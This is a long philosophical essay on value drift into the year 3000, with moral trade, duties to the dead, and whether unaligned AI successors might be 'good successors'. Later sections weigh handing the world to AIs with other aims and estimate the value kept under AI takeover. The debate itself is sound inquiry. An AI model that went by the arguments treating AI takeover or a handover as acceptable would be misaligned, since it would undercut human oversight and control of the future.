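Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines a sect whose members mostly want to make paperclips. They are kind, hardworking and scrupulously law-abiding, and they make everyone else richer. Without cheating anybody, they gradually become the most powerful group and turn most of the universe's resources into paperclips, while everybody else keeps a backyard that is very large by today's standards. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it sharply from murder or theft and considers it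 more like losing a race to settle empty land. Someone who would be satisfied with a few thousand lovely valleys might find them in the backyards, but someone who thinks twice as much beauty is always twice as good would lose nearly everything.

Liberal societies are wary of what Carlsmith calls "meddling preferences", which concern what other people do with things that are properly theirs. Almost any wish about the year 3000 is a meddling preference, because the things it concerns will by then belong to other people.

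Katja Grace made a related point in reply to Hanson. Two people can both value pleasure in the sense that each wants their own, and this gives neither a reason to help the other. We would like powerful successors to want *us* to have pleasure. Grace thought this would be far better in principle than trading with them. The world economy is useful to trade with, but it would be much more useful if it wanted above all to please you.

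In practice Grace expected law to matter more, because it is hard to check what somebody values. If we ask a company to make red paint cheaply, we may find out only later that it has fouled a river. Inspectors already struggle to tell whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and they could hardly tell whether its break policy was the best by some agreed set of values. She made an exception for a world in which a single AI quickly came to control everything, because nobody could then enforce rules against it and its values would decide what happened.

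### Why the strong might obey

Grace had assumed that law would stop protecting humans once AIs became far more powerful than us, but she partly changed her mind. She came to see law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Two things sustain this commitment even without kindness. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before somebody reports the plot, and the people he approaches risk punishment if they keep quiet. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so each robber has reason to fear being robbed next.

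To see how strong the second reason is, suppose the victims own a share s of all property, and everyone else divides it in proportion to what they already have. Each robber's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If the precedent adds a probability p that a given robber will later lose everything, the robbery pays on average only if

(1 − p)/(1 − s) > 1,

which means only if p is less than s. A minority that owns a tenth of everything is safe if the robbers put p above 10%. A minority that owns a millionth is safe if they put it above one in a million, which is good news for retired humans in a rich world.

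But p may be practically zero if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. Settlers who took land from indigenous peoples seldom worried that they would be next. Grace therefore thought humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures than as a separate group with its own laws. Hanson likewise advises living intermingled with powerful strangers and settling disputes with them through the institutions they use among themselves.

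Grace's argument also requires that power be spread among many agents, since three agents who together outweighed everyone else could easily agree on a robbery. She wasn't sure how much of law's present stability comes from compassion, and suggested looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that such groups usually do much better than they would without law, but she hadn't looked into it closely.

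### Paying for what others don't care about

Property can do more for beauty if its owners use it to bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the world is better as a result, and Paul now spares animals on purpose without caring about them. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He includes cases in which one side gains only money, as when Victoria pays somebody to stop eating meat.

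How much a small group can buy depends on how much others have to give up. Suppose lovers of beauty own 1% of all resources in the year 3000, thrifty builders own the rest, and everyone builds bridges. If the lovers build only their own bridges, 1% of bridges are beautiful. But if the builders will make a bridge beautiful for an extra 2% of its cost, the lovers can pay for about half the world's bridges to be beautiful. At an extra 1%, they can pay for nearly all of them.

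Both sides need to trust each other, and Ord distinguishes two problems. Paul might secretly eat bacon, but receipts, inspections and deposits can deal with that. It is harder to know whether he would have given up meat anyway. Patrons of thrifty builders would constantly have this second problem, since many of the bridges might have been beautiful without the payment. Builders might also draw up ugly plans so that someone would pay to improve them. Ord thinks perverse incentives like this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, though people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good.

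Moral trade is also rare so far. Websites helped thousands of Americans swap votes across state lines in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, but a later site, meant to let donors to the two main parties cancel out their donations and send the money to charity instead, closed before it made any trades. Enormous moral bargains in the year 3000 would depend on institutions that hardly exist yet. Forethought expects very advanced AI to help by finding good bargains and making contracts that nobody can break.

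Some bargains produce what Forethought calls hybrid goods. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose each group controls half the resources and values its own good in proportion to the amount. Working alone, each achieves half of what it could with all the resources. If the joint society achieves a fraction h of that maximum for each group, both gain from the bargain when h is above 1/2. At h = 0.9, each gets 90% of its maximum instead of 50%.

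Such a bargain can also serve a third person who wants happy people living among beautiful things. If one group wants only happiness and the other only beauty, a hybrid society gives this third person what they wanted, although neither group shares that person's value.

But if two equally rich groups each want as much as possible of their own good, a hybrid can at most double what each has. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred value systems at once, and doubts that such a thing usually exists. If each group's ideal use of resources is very particular, even two groups may find no hybrid with h above 1/2.

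Having similar values can make bargaining harder. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, and they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Either would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. This resembles Hanson's point about sea views. A lover of classical temples might do better among builders who are indifferent to beauty than among enthusiasts for concrete towers.

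Attitudes are also hard to buy. Lovers of beauty can pay builders to make graceful bridges but not to be moved by them, and can only hope that the habit of building them brings the feeling. Ord mentions Aristotle's view that we become just by doing what is just, and suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a trade may in time grow more compassionate. If this happened to Paul, the trade would have revived the value it was meant to replace.

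### One galaxy for the majority

The most promising bargains are between people who want different amounts. Forethought imagines that most people would be content with common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach. The minority would give up only one galaxy out of about 20 billion, so both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The minority can be small because the majority has little desire for the other galaxies. Similarly, a rich collector with a passion for Roman coins showing Julius Caesar can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few of their owners want them as badly as he does.

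If this works, present values may be realized even if only a few descendants share them, as long as those few own property. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models the idea with three types of powerful people. The easygoing ones bid for nearby galaxies and don't care about the rest. A few, whom the essay calls bodhisattvas, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. Their rivals want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as keeping it empty. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, with equal resources on average, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of the distant galaxies.

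If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the share of the distant galaxies that bodhisattvas can expect depends on how many people hold power.

| People who share power | Expected share for bodhisattvas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

A single ruler is almost certainly not a bodhisattva, so concentrated power nearly eliminates the benefit. Once power is widely shared, adding more people makes little difference, and the ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals matters instead. If rivals were ten times as common, the share would level off at about 9%. The model also treats powerful people as a random sample of humanity, whereas people who seize power together tend to be alike.

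It also assumes that most people are easygoing. Forethought suspects that this could change, because great wealth may satisfy people's limited wants and leave them pursuing the unlimited ones. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the cosmos between ordinary values nearby and exotic ones far away, puts the chance of something like this division at about 5%. The division requires that the two kinds of value have comparable influence and call for different resources, that those resources go to whoever wants them most, and that the arrangement lasts.

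If nearly everyone has unlimited wants, a value may still prevail by being widespread, even if nobody holds it strongly. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each of them values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as civilizations of happy, flourishing people, and cares almost nothing about copies of anyone else. Without an agreement, they each fill their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all agreed to create flourishing civilizations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which would make them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

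People benefit from such an agreement only if their number exceeds the factor by which each prefers their private good, in this case a thousand. A single ruler would therefore never choose the flourishing civilizations. The agreement is also hard to keep, since each person would most like to keep making copies while the others honor it. Forethought notes that governments have usually dealt with this problem by taxing people, and isn't confident that voluntary contracts could do so instead.

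### Threats and bans

Caring about something also gives other people a way to hurt you. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably wish Alice had never existed.

Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats and 99% to create good things. If a unit of bad counts as much as a unit of good, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the loss is small. If a unit of bad counts a hundred times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. Ordinary law forbids blackmail and threats of violence, but Forethought suspects it would be very hard to draft a rule that excluded every threat of this kind.

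If nobody in the year 3000 minded cruelty to animals, Alice would have no reason to threaten it. So a surviving minority that cares about animals can pay to protect them, but can also put them at risk. Still, if nobody minded, there might be a great deal of cruelty for convenience, which such a minority could at least pay to stop.

Majorities can also make a good unavailable at any price by banning it. Forethought gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban although a minority values them highly and they arguably do little social harm. Thrifty builders might likewise outlaw ornament as waste, and then no patron could buy it. A constitution that protected minorities would help, so bargaining depends on law for more than enforcing contracts.

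Some disputes can't be settled by division. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* imagines one person who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who thinks life in a fully managed environment is a kind of torture. Giving each of them half the universe would leave both horrified by what happened in the other's half.

### The wishes of the living and the dead

Someone who loves beauty today can't bargain with the people of the year 3000, because they can do nothing for us in return. If nobody alive then loves beauty, there will be no patrons to pay for it either. Descendants might still make beautiful things because they knew we wanted them to.

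Carlsmith thinks an important part of being nice is responding directly to what other people want. A nice person gives others' preferences some weight in themselves, helps them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice, and doesn't kill or oppress them for having odd tastes. This is much less than trying to satisfy everyone's preferences equally, which Carlsmith rejects partly because some people are sadists. A nice builder might add a ton of steel to a bridge to give it a graceful curve that his neighbor loves, even if he doesn't find the curve appealing himself.

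Descendants may not remain kind. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that kindness was only one of many ways for our ancestors to form alliances, and that a reputation for honesty could have served the same purpose. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* instead proposes that we predict what people want by simulating them, and that a mind that can do this already has most of what it needs to want their preferences fulfilled. Con artists are hard to reconcile with this hypothesis, since they can be excellent at predicting what their victims want without wanting to fulfill it. We can probably rely on human kindness for the next few generations, but it may be less reliable over longer periods. Forethought compares a related hope, that other people will still share your preferences after everyone has reflected at length, to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

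We seem to extend kindness to the dead in some cases, though even kind people might leave them out because they can't ask for anything or feel disappointed. Suppose you have told your best friend a secret. A contributor to AskPhilosophers suggests that your friend's reason to keep it may disappear if you stop minding who knows, but persists if you die still minding. On this view, dying is different from changing your mind, as it is for anyone who wants something for the future whether or not they live to see it.

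Walter Ott denies in *Are There Duties To The Dead?* that we have duties to the dead. Mrs White devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat, which her son Jimmy inherits. If Jimmy has a duty to keep it going, Ott asks to whom he owes it, since Mrs White no longer exists. Dorsey (2022), in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, agrees that honouring the wishes of the dead is puzzling, but thinks those wishes matter for reasons other than the well-being or interests of the dead. An anti-realist can leave the argument about duties open. Jimmy may keep the laundromat simply because he cares what his mother wanted, and people in the year 3000 could care in the same way about what we wanted.

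Jimmy would also have to work out what she wanted. Perhaps she wanted the laundromat to stay open, or perhaps she wanted him to have a secure living, which he might get by selling it. Descendants would have the same problem interpreting our wishes, and they would be tempted to choose whichever interpretation was easiest for them to fulfil.

People today honor the wishes of the dead unevenly. The legal scholar Smolensky observes that the law usually upholds wills and burial requests even when the living would prefer something else, and sometimes lets a will order the destruction of property. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, discusses conditional bequests, such as money left to grandchildren provided that they marry within a religion, or to a wife provided that she smokes at least five cigarettes a day. The grandchildren may comply without believing in the religion, so this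 condition also secures only their conduct. Yet businesses feel no obligation to follow a dead founder's plans, as Lam (2017) points out in *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead*. This suggests that obedience to the dead comes more from courts and money than from regard for them.

A trust can pay living people to fulfil its dead founder's wish, even if they have no regard for the founder. At 2% a year after inflation, $1,000 left today would grow to about $240 billion by the year 3000. But if war, revolution or a new statute has a 1% chance of ending the trust each year, its chance of lasting that long is only about 1 in 18,000. The people of the year 3000 might also resent the trust. Lam argues that there is no sound principled case for rights over wealth after death, and he worries about an economy that serves the preferences of a past aristocracy.

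People have a selfish reason to respect the dead, because they expect to die too. Lam thinks we honor the wishes of the dead partly in the hope that later people will honor ours. This is like Grace's second reason for obeying the law, except that each generation knows it will be in the vulnerable group. However, this reason applies only to people who care what happens after their death and think their own conduct sets a precedent. Lam calls the practice vain and would rather let the living decide what is best for themselves.

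Even respectful descendants couldn't satisfy all their predecessors, because some wanted more theaters and others wanted every theater closed. Descendants would also refuse some requests outright, just as we would ignore a slaveholder's wish that his slaves stay in the family. A harmless wish that takes few resources to fulfill, such as that a few valleys stay lovely, therefore has the best chance of being honored. Someone who wants as much beauty as the universe can hold is asking for far more than people usually give out of courtesy.

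Trade can preserve beauty in the year 3000 only if some people still love it and own enough to pay for it, but everyone else can be indifferent. Regard for the dead doesn't require anyone to still love beauty. People who had lost interest in beauty, worship and chess might still look after some valleys, temples and chess clubs for the sake of those who had loved them, so long as they kept one value, respect for their predecessors' wishes. But that value can drift too, and the valleys, temples and chess clubs would then lose their protection together.

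## When drift would be an improvement by present values

Drift could leave the world better, by the standards of people alive today, than it would be without drift. Thrifty builders in the year 3000 who no longer love beauty might put up lovelier bridges than descendants who loved it but had no eye for it. If so, someone who cares only that lovely bridges exist should be glad that the love of beauty died out.

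### Better than what?

Whether drift is an improvement depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose someone who loves beauty gives four histories these invented scores.

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Descendants go on loving beauty of their own accord | 10 |
| Descendants come to care about economy of material instead | 6 |
| Schools and censors make everybody go on loving beauty | 4 |
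| Humanity dies out | 0 |

Drift is 4 points worse than the first history, but 2 points better than the third and 6 better than the last. People who lament drift tend to compare it with the first history, while people who would tolerate it tend to compare it with the third. For a decision, the right comparison is with what would actually happen if people tried to prevent the drift, including the side effects.

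Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make their descendants more Greek. The question is misleading because, as Carlsmith replies, almost everyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. If a mistake filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad of their values too. A better test is whether the Greeks would have been glad of the change once they had understood it and thought it over. Perhaps Aristotle would have come to agree that slavery is wrong, and people with deferential values could welcome a change of that kind. But as Carlsmith reads him, Hanson thinks that reasoning had little to do with the change, and that our values would have horrified the Greeks even on reflection. If so, the drift was a loss by Greek standards.

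If present values concern only what descendants bring about, drift can't improve on descendants who share those values and always choose the best of the same options. But drift could be an improvement if descendants who share present values would be bad at realizing them, if drift brings resources that would not otherwise exist, or if present values favor letting descendants choose their own values.

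### Aims that other motives serve better

People often become happier by caring about something other than happiness. A guest who spends a party checking whether she is enjoying it will probably enjoy it less than one who is absorbed in a conversation. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism.

Parfit develops the idea in the first part of *Reasons and Persons*. He considers the theory that it is rational for each of us to do whatever would make our own life go best, and calls such a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to follow it end up worse off by its own standard. In one of his examples, a writer named Kate wants above all for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she sometimes collapses from exhaustion and is depressed for a while. But if she cared much less about her books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall.

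Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, since the theory implies that Kate should keep whichever motives will make her life go best. He says much the same about consequentialism, which gives everyone the aim of making outcomes as good as possible. People who acted only on that aim would have to give up most of the love and ambition that make life worth living, so the outcome would be worse. A consequentialist should therefore want people to have other motives as well, even though a mother who loves her child will sometimes help the child when she could have helped a stranger more.

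By the same reasoning, if you want our descendants in the year 3000 to be happy, you may have reason to hope that they love chess, gardens and each other, and seldom think about happiness.

But Kate still believes that her own happiness matters. If her devotion to her books made her permanently miserable, she would have a reason to loosen it. Descendants who had stopped caring about happiness altogether would have no such reason, so they might not correct the problem. Suppose that descendants who love chess and gardens get 12 units of happiness per generation, while descendants who pursue happiness directly get 10. Suppose also that each generation has a 3% chance that the link between gardens and happiness breaks for good, after which the gardeners get only 2. The gardeners' expected score drops below 10 in the eighth generation and is about 5 by the 39th. It would help if a few people still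 cared about happiness and could warn the others.

People can also serve a value badly because they act more on their other values. Imagine a woman who would rather animals didn't suffer and would love somebody to find out how life began, but who spends nearly all her money on herself and buys the cheapest chicken. If the people of the year 3000 had exactly her values, they would do the same. Her taste for comfort gives her little reason to want this, since it is a taste for her own comfort and she will be dead. The things she wants from the year 3000 are mostly the ones she neglects today.

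She might therefore do better with descendants less selfish than she is. If she gives 2% of her income to animals and research and they gave 20%, both causes would get ten times the share, even though her descendants cared no more about either cause than she does. Her descendants might not even need to care about animals. People who gave up meat because it disgusted them would spare as many chickens as people who gave it up out of pity.

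She probably also cares about her descendants' welfare, and people look after themselves partly out of self-interest. Unselfish people can also do more damage when they have the wrong cause. A selfish builder flattens a lovely valley only when it pays, but one devoted to using as little material as possible might do it at his own expense. So she should welcome a decline in selfishness only if she has some idea of what would replace it.

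### More resources for stranger people

Hanson accepts drift mainly for the sake of growth. In Lantz's paraphrase, he worries that people will foresee the strange changes technology could bring, agree worldwide to avoid them, and become a "quiet" civilization. Such a civilization would keep its descendants from changing much, never leave the solar system, and slowly decay. He thinks we have already made one choice like this with nuclear power, and that we could otherwise be using ten times as much energy.

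The alternative is to let colonists leave for other stars. After that, nobody could coordinate the whole civilization or decide which changes to allow, and our descendants would fill the nearest million galaxies. Hanson would choose this "loud" future even though its inhabitants would be very weird by our standards and have very different values. Grace objected that you could secure vast resources for your descendants and still find nothing of value in what they had become.

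Suppose that a civilization which keeps its values achieves a total of 1. If it lets them drift, its resources grow a hundredfold. There is then a 10% chance that each unit of resources is worth 0.2 by present values, and otherwise the units are worth nothing. The expected total with drift is

0.1 × 100 × 0.2 = 2.

Someone with linear values should accept the drift. Suppose instead a person's values are bounded, so that a total of T scores 1 − e^(−T), which never quite reaches 1. Keeping the values then scores 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Drift has a 10% chance of a total of 20, which scores almost exactly 1, so its expected score is about 0.10. This person should refuse the drift because its expected score is lower.

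The drift is worth accepting if the chance of a good result is above 5% with linear values, or above 63% with this bounded formula. Further growth can't lower the 63% threshold, because the formula caps the value of any total at 1.

The bounded result changes if the drift is not all or nothing. Suppose each of the 100 units is a separate colony with its own 10% chance of being worth 0.2. Then about ten colonies will probably have some value.

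| | Values kept | Drift, with all colonies alike | Drift, with each colony separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected linear score | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected bounded score | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Both kinds of person should now accept the drift. So before rejecting Hanson's loud future, a person with bounded values should ask whether the colonies would all drift in the same direction.

Hanson expects a lot of variety. He says that if civilization spreads out, both sides of any dispute, such as whether *Star Trek* is better than *Star Wars*, will get more room, including the side we favor. He thinks AI descendants would carry on our disputes, including the one between Plato and Aristotle, and would feel just as strongly about them. Grace said that today's chatbots can only pretend, briefly, to care about *Star Trek*, and Hanson answered that their descendants really will care. But he also expects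 descendants to adapt to their circumstances, and if every colony faces the same competition, they may all lose the same things.

Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though he wouldn't be thrilled. That suggests he would value each unit well above zero for most human cultures. But he credited this to how physical, biological humans work, so his optimism may not extend to descendants who are no longer biological.

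Growth also multiplies anything bad. If there were an additional 5% chance that every unit would be worth −0.5, perhaps because the colonies used miserable workers, the expected linear total would fall from 2 to −0.5. Drift would then be worse than keeping the values, and worse than an empty universe.

The choice between loud and quiet leaves out a future in which people expand *and* keep their values, which would be worth 100 on the linear scale. Even a 3% chance of achieving this, with nothing if they failed, would have an expected total of 3, which is higher than the total from drift. Hanson doesn't think controlling distant descendants is feasible, whereas Shulman's Eudaimonians were supposed to check that their own colonists still cared about happiness. Carlsmith thinks that if we expect drift to produce a world that would look worthless to us even after full reflection, we have a reason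 to influence future values more. He is uneasy about such control and would want it to leave room for changes we would endorse.

### Letting descendants choose

When Grace asked whether we should at least try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what we care about, Hanson said this seemed neither feasible nor fair. We choose who we want to be, and he saw no reason our descendants shouldn't do the same. He compared them to children, whom we raise to be like us but let choose some things for themselves.

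Many people care about being fair to descendants. Someone who does may have an additional reason to rank the four histories much as the lover of beauty did. She would most like descendants to choose beauty freely. If they won't, she may still rather let them freely choose economy than have censors keep them loyal to beauty. She wants them to have the freedom that makes drift possible, even though she doesn't want the drift itself.

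This reason applies best to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, and is weaker when our choice determines who will exist. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Choosing what kinds of minds to build might likewise not be brainwashing, although raising children so that they can't question their upbringing is different.

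Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, describes a broader wish for successors to do well. He would consider it a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun, even if he could barely understand it. He distinguishes selfish desires, such as his liking for vanilla ice cream, from inclusive ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and wanting aliens to get what they want. He wants successors to share his inclusive desires but doesn't care whether they share his selfish ones.

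He adds that inclusive desires are still *ours*, and that other minds won't find them compelling just because they are broad. We might think fondly of an alien ant-queen and hope she gets what she wants, but this wouldn't make her think fondly of us. An anti-realist should agree, since a wish for all kinds of minds to flourish is one value among others, and descendants could lose it just as they could lose the love of vanilla. Someone who has this wish may be delighted to see tastes drift, but if the wish itself drifted, it could be a disaster for every mind that depended on it.

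A reader's comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* raises a problem for any case for drift that rests on goodwill. The reader hates factory farming, would spend a large part of their resources to end it, and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. So you can wish chickens well without wanting them to exist. Similarly, you could be glad that the people of the year 3000 were flourishing in their own way without having had any reason to prefer them to the people who might have lived instead.

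Christiano, also in the comments, thought that Soares had misdescribed the people he was arguing with, among them Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. In Christiano's summary, they grant that a universe shaped by what humans want would be better from a human point of view. But they don't think we should make huge sacrifices for it, or make AIs do our bidding forever, because we wouldn't want others to treat us that way. They add that we have benefited from earlier changes in values. On this reading, the case for accepting drift is that preventing it would require conduct that present values condemn, and someone can accept that case without thinking that strange successors would do better things with the universe.

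### A number for how much successors count

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the concern for successors a number. They model an economy in which AI agents do more work than people can check. Some of the unchecked work departs from what anybody intended but still uses up real resources. Let C be what humans consume and X be what goes to these agents. Total welfare is then

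W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λS(X)] dt,

where U and S give the value of each, r is the rate at which the future counts for less, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the agents are parasites and X is pure waste. If λ is 1, they are our evolutionary descendants and X is the next generation's consumption. Human consumption could then fall to nothing without making the total worse, provided that the agents' civilization was good enough.

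"Good enough" depends on the alternative. If U and S are both square roots and λ is 1, dividing 100 units works as it did for welfare and beauty, so an equal split scores 14.1 and giving everything to either side scores only 10. A complete handover makes sense only if it increases the total. If the agents could turn the 100 units into 400 once humans were out of the way, a handover would score 20λ, which would beat the best division of the original 100 if λ were above about 0.58.

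Catalini and colleagues treat λ as a philosophical choice, and an anti-realist can read it as describing what someone now cares about. The discount rate also matters. At 1% a year, a benefit in the year 3000 counts for about 1/17,000 of the same benefit today, so even a λ of 1 would give people little reason to care about successors that far away. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that enhancing human abilities might make the choice of λ unnecessary, if augmented humans and advanced AIs came to see the world in the same way. But they concede that agreeing about physics doesn't mean having the same goals.

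A single weight also leaves it unclear whether we are giving weight to the AIs' experiences or to whatever they are trying to bring about.

### Christiano's good successor

In his essay on AI successors, Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI deserves kindness with whether it would do something worthwhile with the universe. An AI might be able to suffer, so that we ought to treat it kindly, and still want to do something worthless. People who think of AIs as our children imagine them spreading through space and making strange art. Christiano thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing profit in some strange way. He also expected that people would soon be able to build AIs that were very good at *seeming* to deserve sympathy, and that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

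He defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operators want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and an aligned AI scores 1, a good successor has to score at least 0.9. An unaligned AI, which has aims of its own, might still reach that score.

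His main example is deliberately far-fetched. People simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces intelligent beings whose civilization is slightly less advanced than ours. Then they show these beings the real world and hand it over. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from whoever was simulating it. All of 100 such civilizations would still have a world to live in, whereas about ten would die out if each took the gamble.

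Some civilizations might cheat by accepting a new world without giving one up. So Christiano would test the simulated beings first, and hand over the world only to those who would do the same for others. They would also have to be selective, because beings who gave their world to anyone might give it to the cheats. One reader thought predicting how aliens would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano, who had already called the whole idea "completely insane," thought one could learn a lot by running the simulated beings through many situations.

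Christiano takes it seriously because of the golden rule. If our positions were reversed, we would want the simulated beings to let us out. There may also be a selfish reason, since someone might be simulating us and watching how we treat others. Christiano also suspects that a civilization's worth doesn't depend on very fine details of its history. It would be odd to think that lives on simulated planets were worth less because the planets were 10% smaller than real ones.

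Even so, he would strongly prefer to build an aligned AI, because it would leave our options open. Suppose there is a probability g that some successor would turn out to be worth 1, and that otherwise it would be worth 0. Handing over now scores g. If people kept control and found out first, they could hand over if the successor was good, and otherwise do something worth, say, 0.8. That scores

g + 0.8(1 − g),

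which is higher than g unless the successor is certain to be good. Waiting has its own dangers, though. If there is a 10% chance of extinction in the meantime, waiting scores only nine tenths as much, and handing over at once is better if g is above about 0.88.

The calculation assumes that waiting teaches people what they need to know. Hanson doubts this. Lantz paraphrases him as saying that if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much, because we learn about many things only by doing them. That seems right about computers and may be partly right about unfamiliar ways of life. But people in 1960 could build a bad computer and throw it away, which isn't possible with a successor who has taken control of the world.

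### Some guesses

Nobody has measured how much of what a person values would be realized if others controlled the future, but several researchers have guessed. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked people who work on AI alignment whether a world with an aligned AI would be better by their own values than a world with an unaligned one, and how much this depended on who controlled the aligned AI. One reply gives rough numbers for both questions, using reasoning much like Greenblatt's in his debate with Barnett. The table lists these numbers with Greenblatt's figures from that debate and a guess by Christiano.

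| Guess | Value kept if other humans are in control | Value kept if AIs with other aims are in control |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | no figure | 25%, but it could be anything from 0% to over 90% |
| Greenblatt | 5% to 20% | 1% to 5% |
| A reply to Neyman | about two thirds | about a ninth |
| Another reply to Neyman | no figure | probably less than nothing |

The rows are not strictly comparable because their benchmarks differ. Christiano's 25% is a share of the value that people would lose by building an unaligned AI, while the first reply compares each case with a future that its author controlled. The reply's author writes that human control "only loses like 1/3 of the value", but the one-ninth that follows must be the share that AIs would keep, so the one-third may also have been meant as a share kept. The author calls the numbers "incredibly unconfident."

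The other respondent expects AI control to be worse than nothing, partly because they give some extra weight to preventing suffering. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that many low estimates come from picturing an AI that wants only paperclips.

The reply that gave AIs a ninth also ranks AI control somewhat below a future in which no civilization from Earth ever spreads through space, because aliens might then use the resources for something better. But it ranks AI control considerably above a future in which nobody uses those resources at all. On this view, whether a takeover by strange successors would be better than extinction depends partly on whether there are aliens.

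### Whether a good successor has to agree with us

One reader of Christiano's essay thought that the idea of a good but unaligned successor undermines itself. If you would hand the universe to the simulated beings, surely you expect them to be friendly and to care about something like what you care about, so you are calling them good because they are aligned.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned." By Christiano's definition, the simulated beings are not aligned because they aren't trying to do what we want, even if what they want turns out to be very good. But the reader also had a point about how Christiano chooses them. He tests whether they would give up their own world to others who deserved it, and passing that test means sharing a value that he holds. They can differ from us about music, marriage and gods, but not about the golden rule. Similarly, Soares doesn't need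 successors to share our taste for ice cream, but wants them to care about other minds "as we do."

Even when we want to help very different creatures, we may also want them to share our values. Soares says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that ended with the fish learning the meaning of friendship. Christiano replies that most people would ask the beneficiaries first, and try something else if they hated the idea. On both accounts the fish benefit from a value we hold, but only Christiano's leaves them free to stay as they are.

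A successor can be good without sharing any of our values, just as the gardeners can be happy without caring about happiness. When choosing a successor, we may still look for one that shares a value or two, because its values are some of the best evidence we have about what it will do.

Another reader of Christiano's essay suggested a test that falls between these, in which a successor passes if you could imagine wanting what it wants after changing only inessential facts about yourself. If you had grown up elsewhere, you might have loved scents instead of music, but perhaps you could not have been indifferent to pain and still been anything like yourself. The reader admitted to having no good answer to which facts are essential, and people who disagree about that will disagree about which successors pass.

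One person who replied to Neyman had given up looking for such a test. They thought every criterion for a good successor was very brittle, and had decided that favoring humans works approximately, most of the time. They would rather not lock in anybody's 2024 values, including their own, but thought locking them in might be good enough if the likely alternatives were bad enough.
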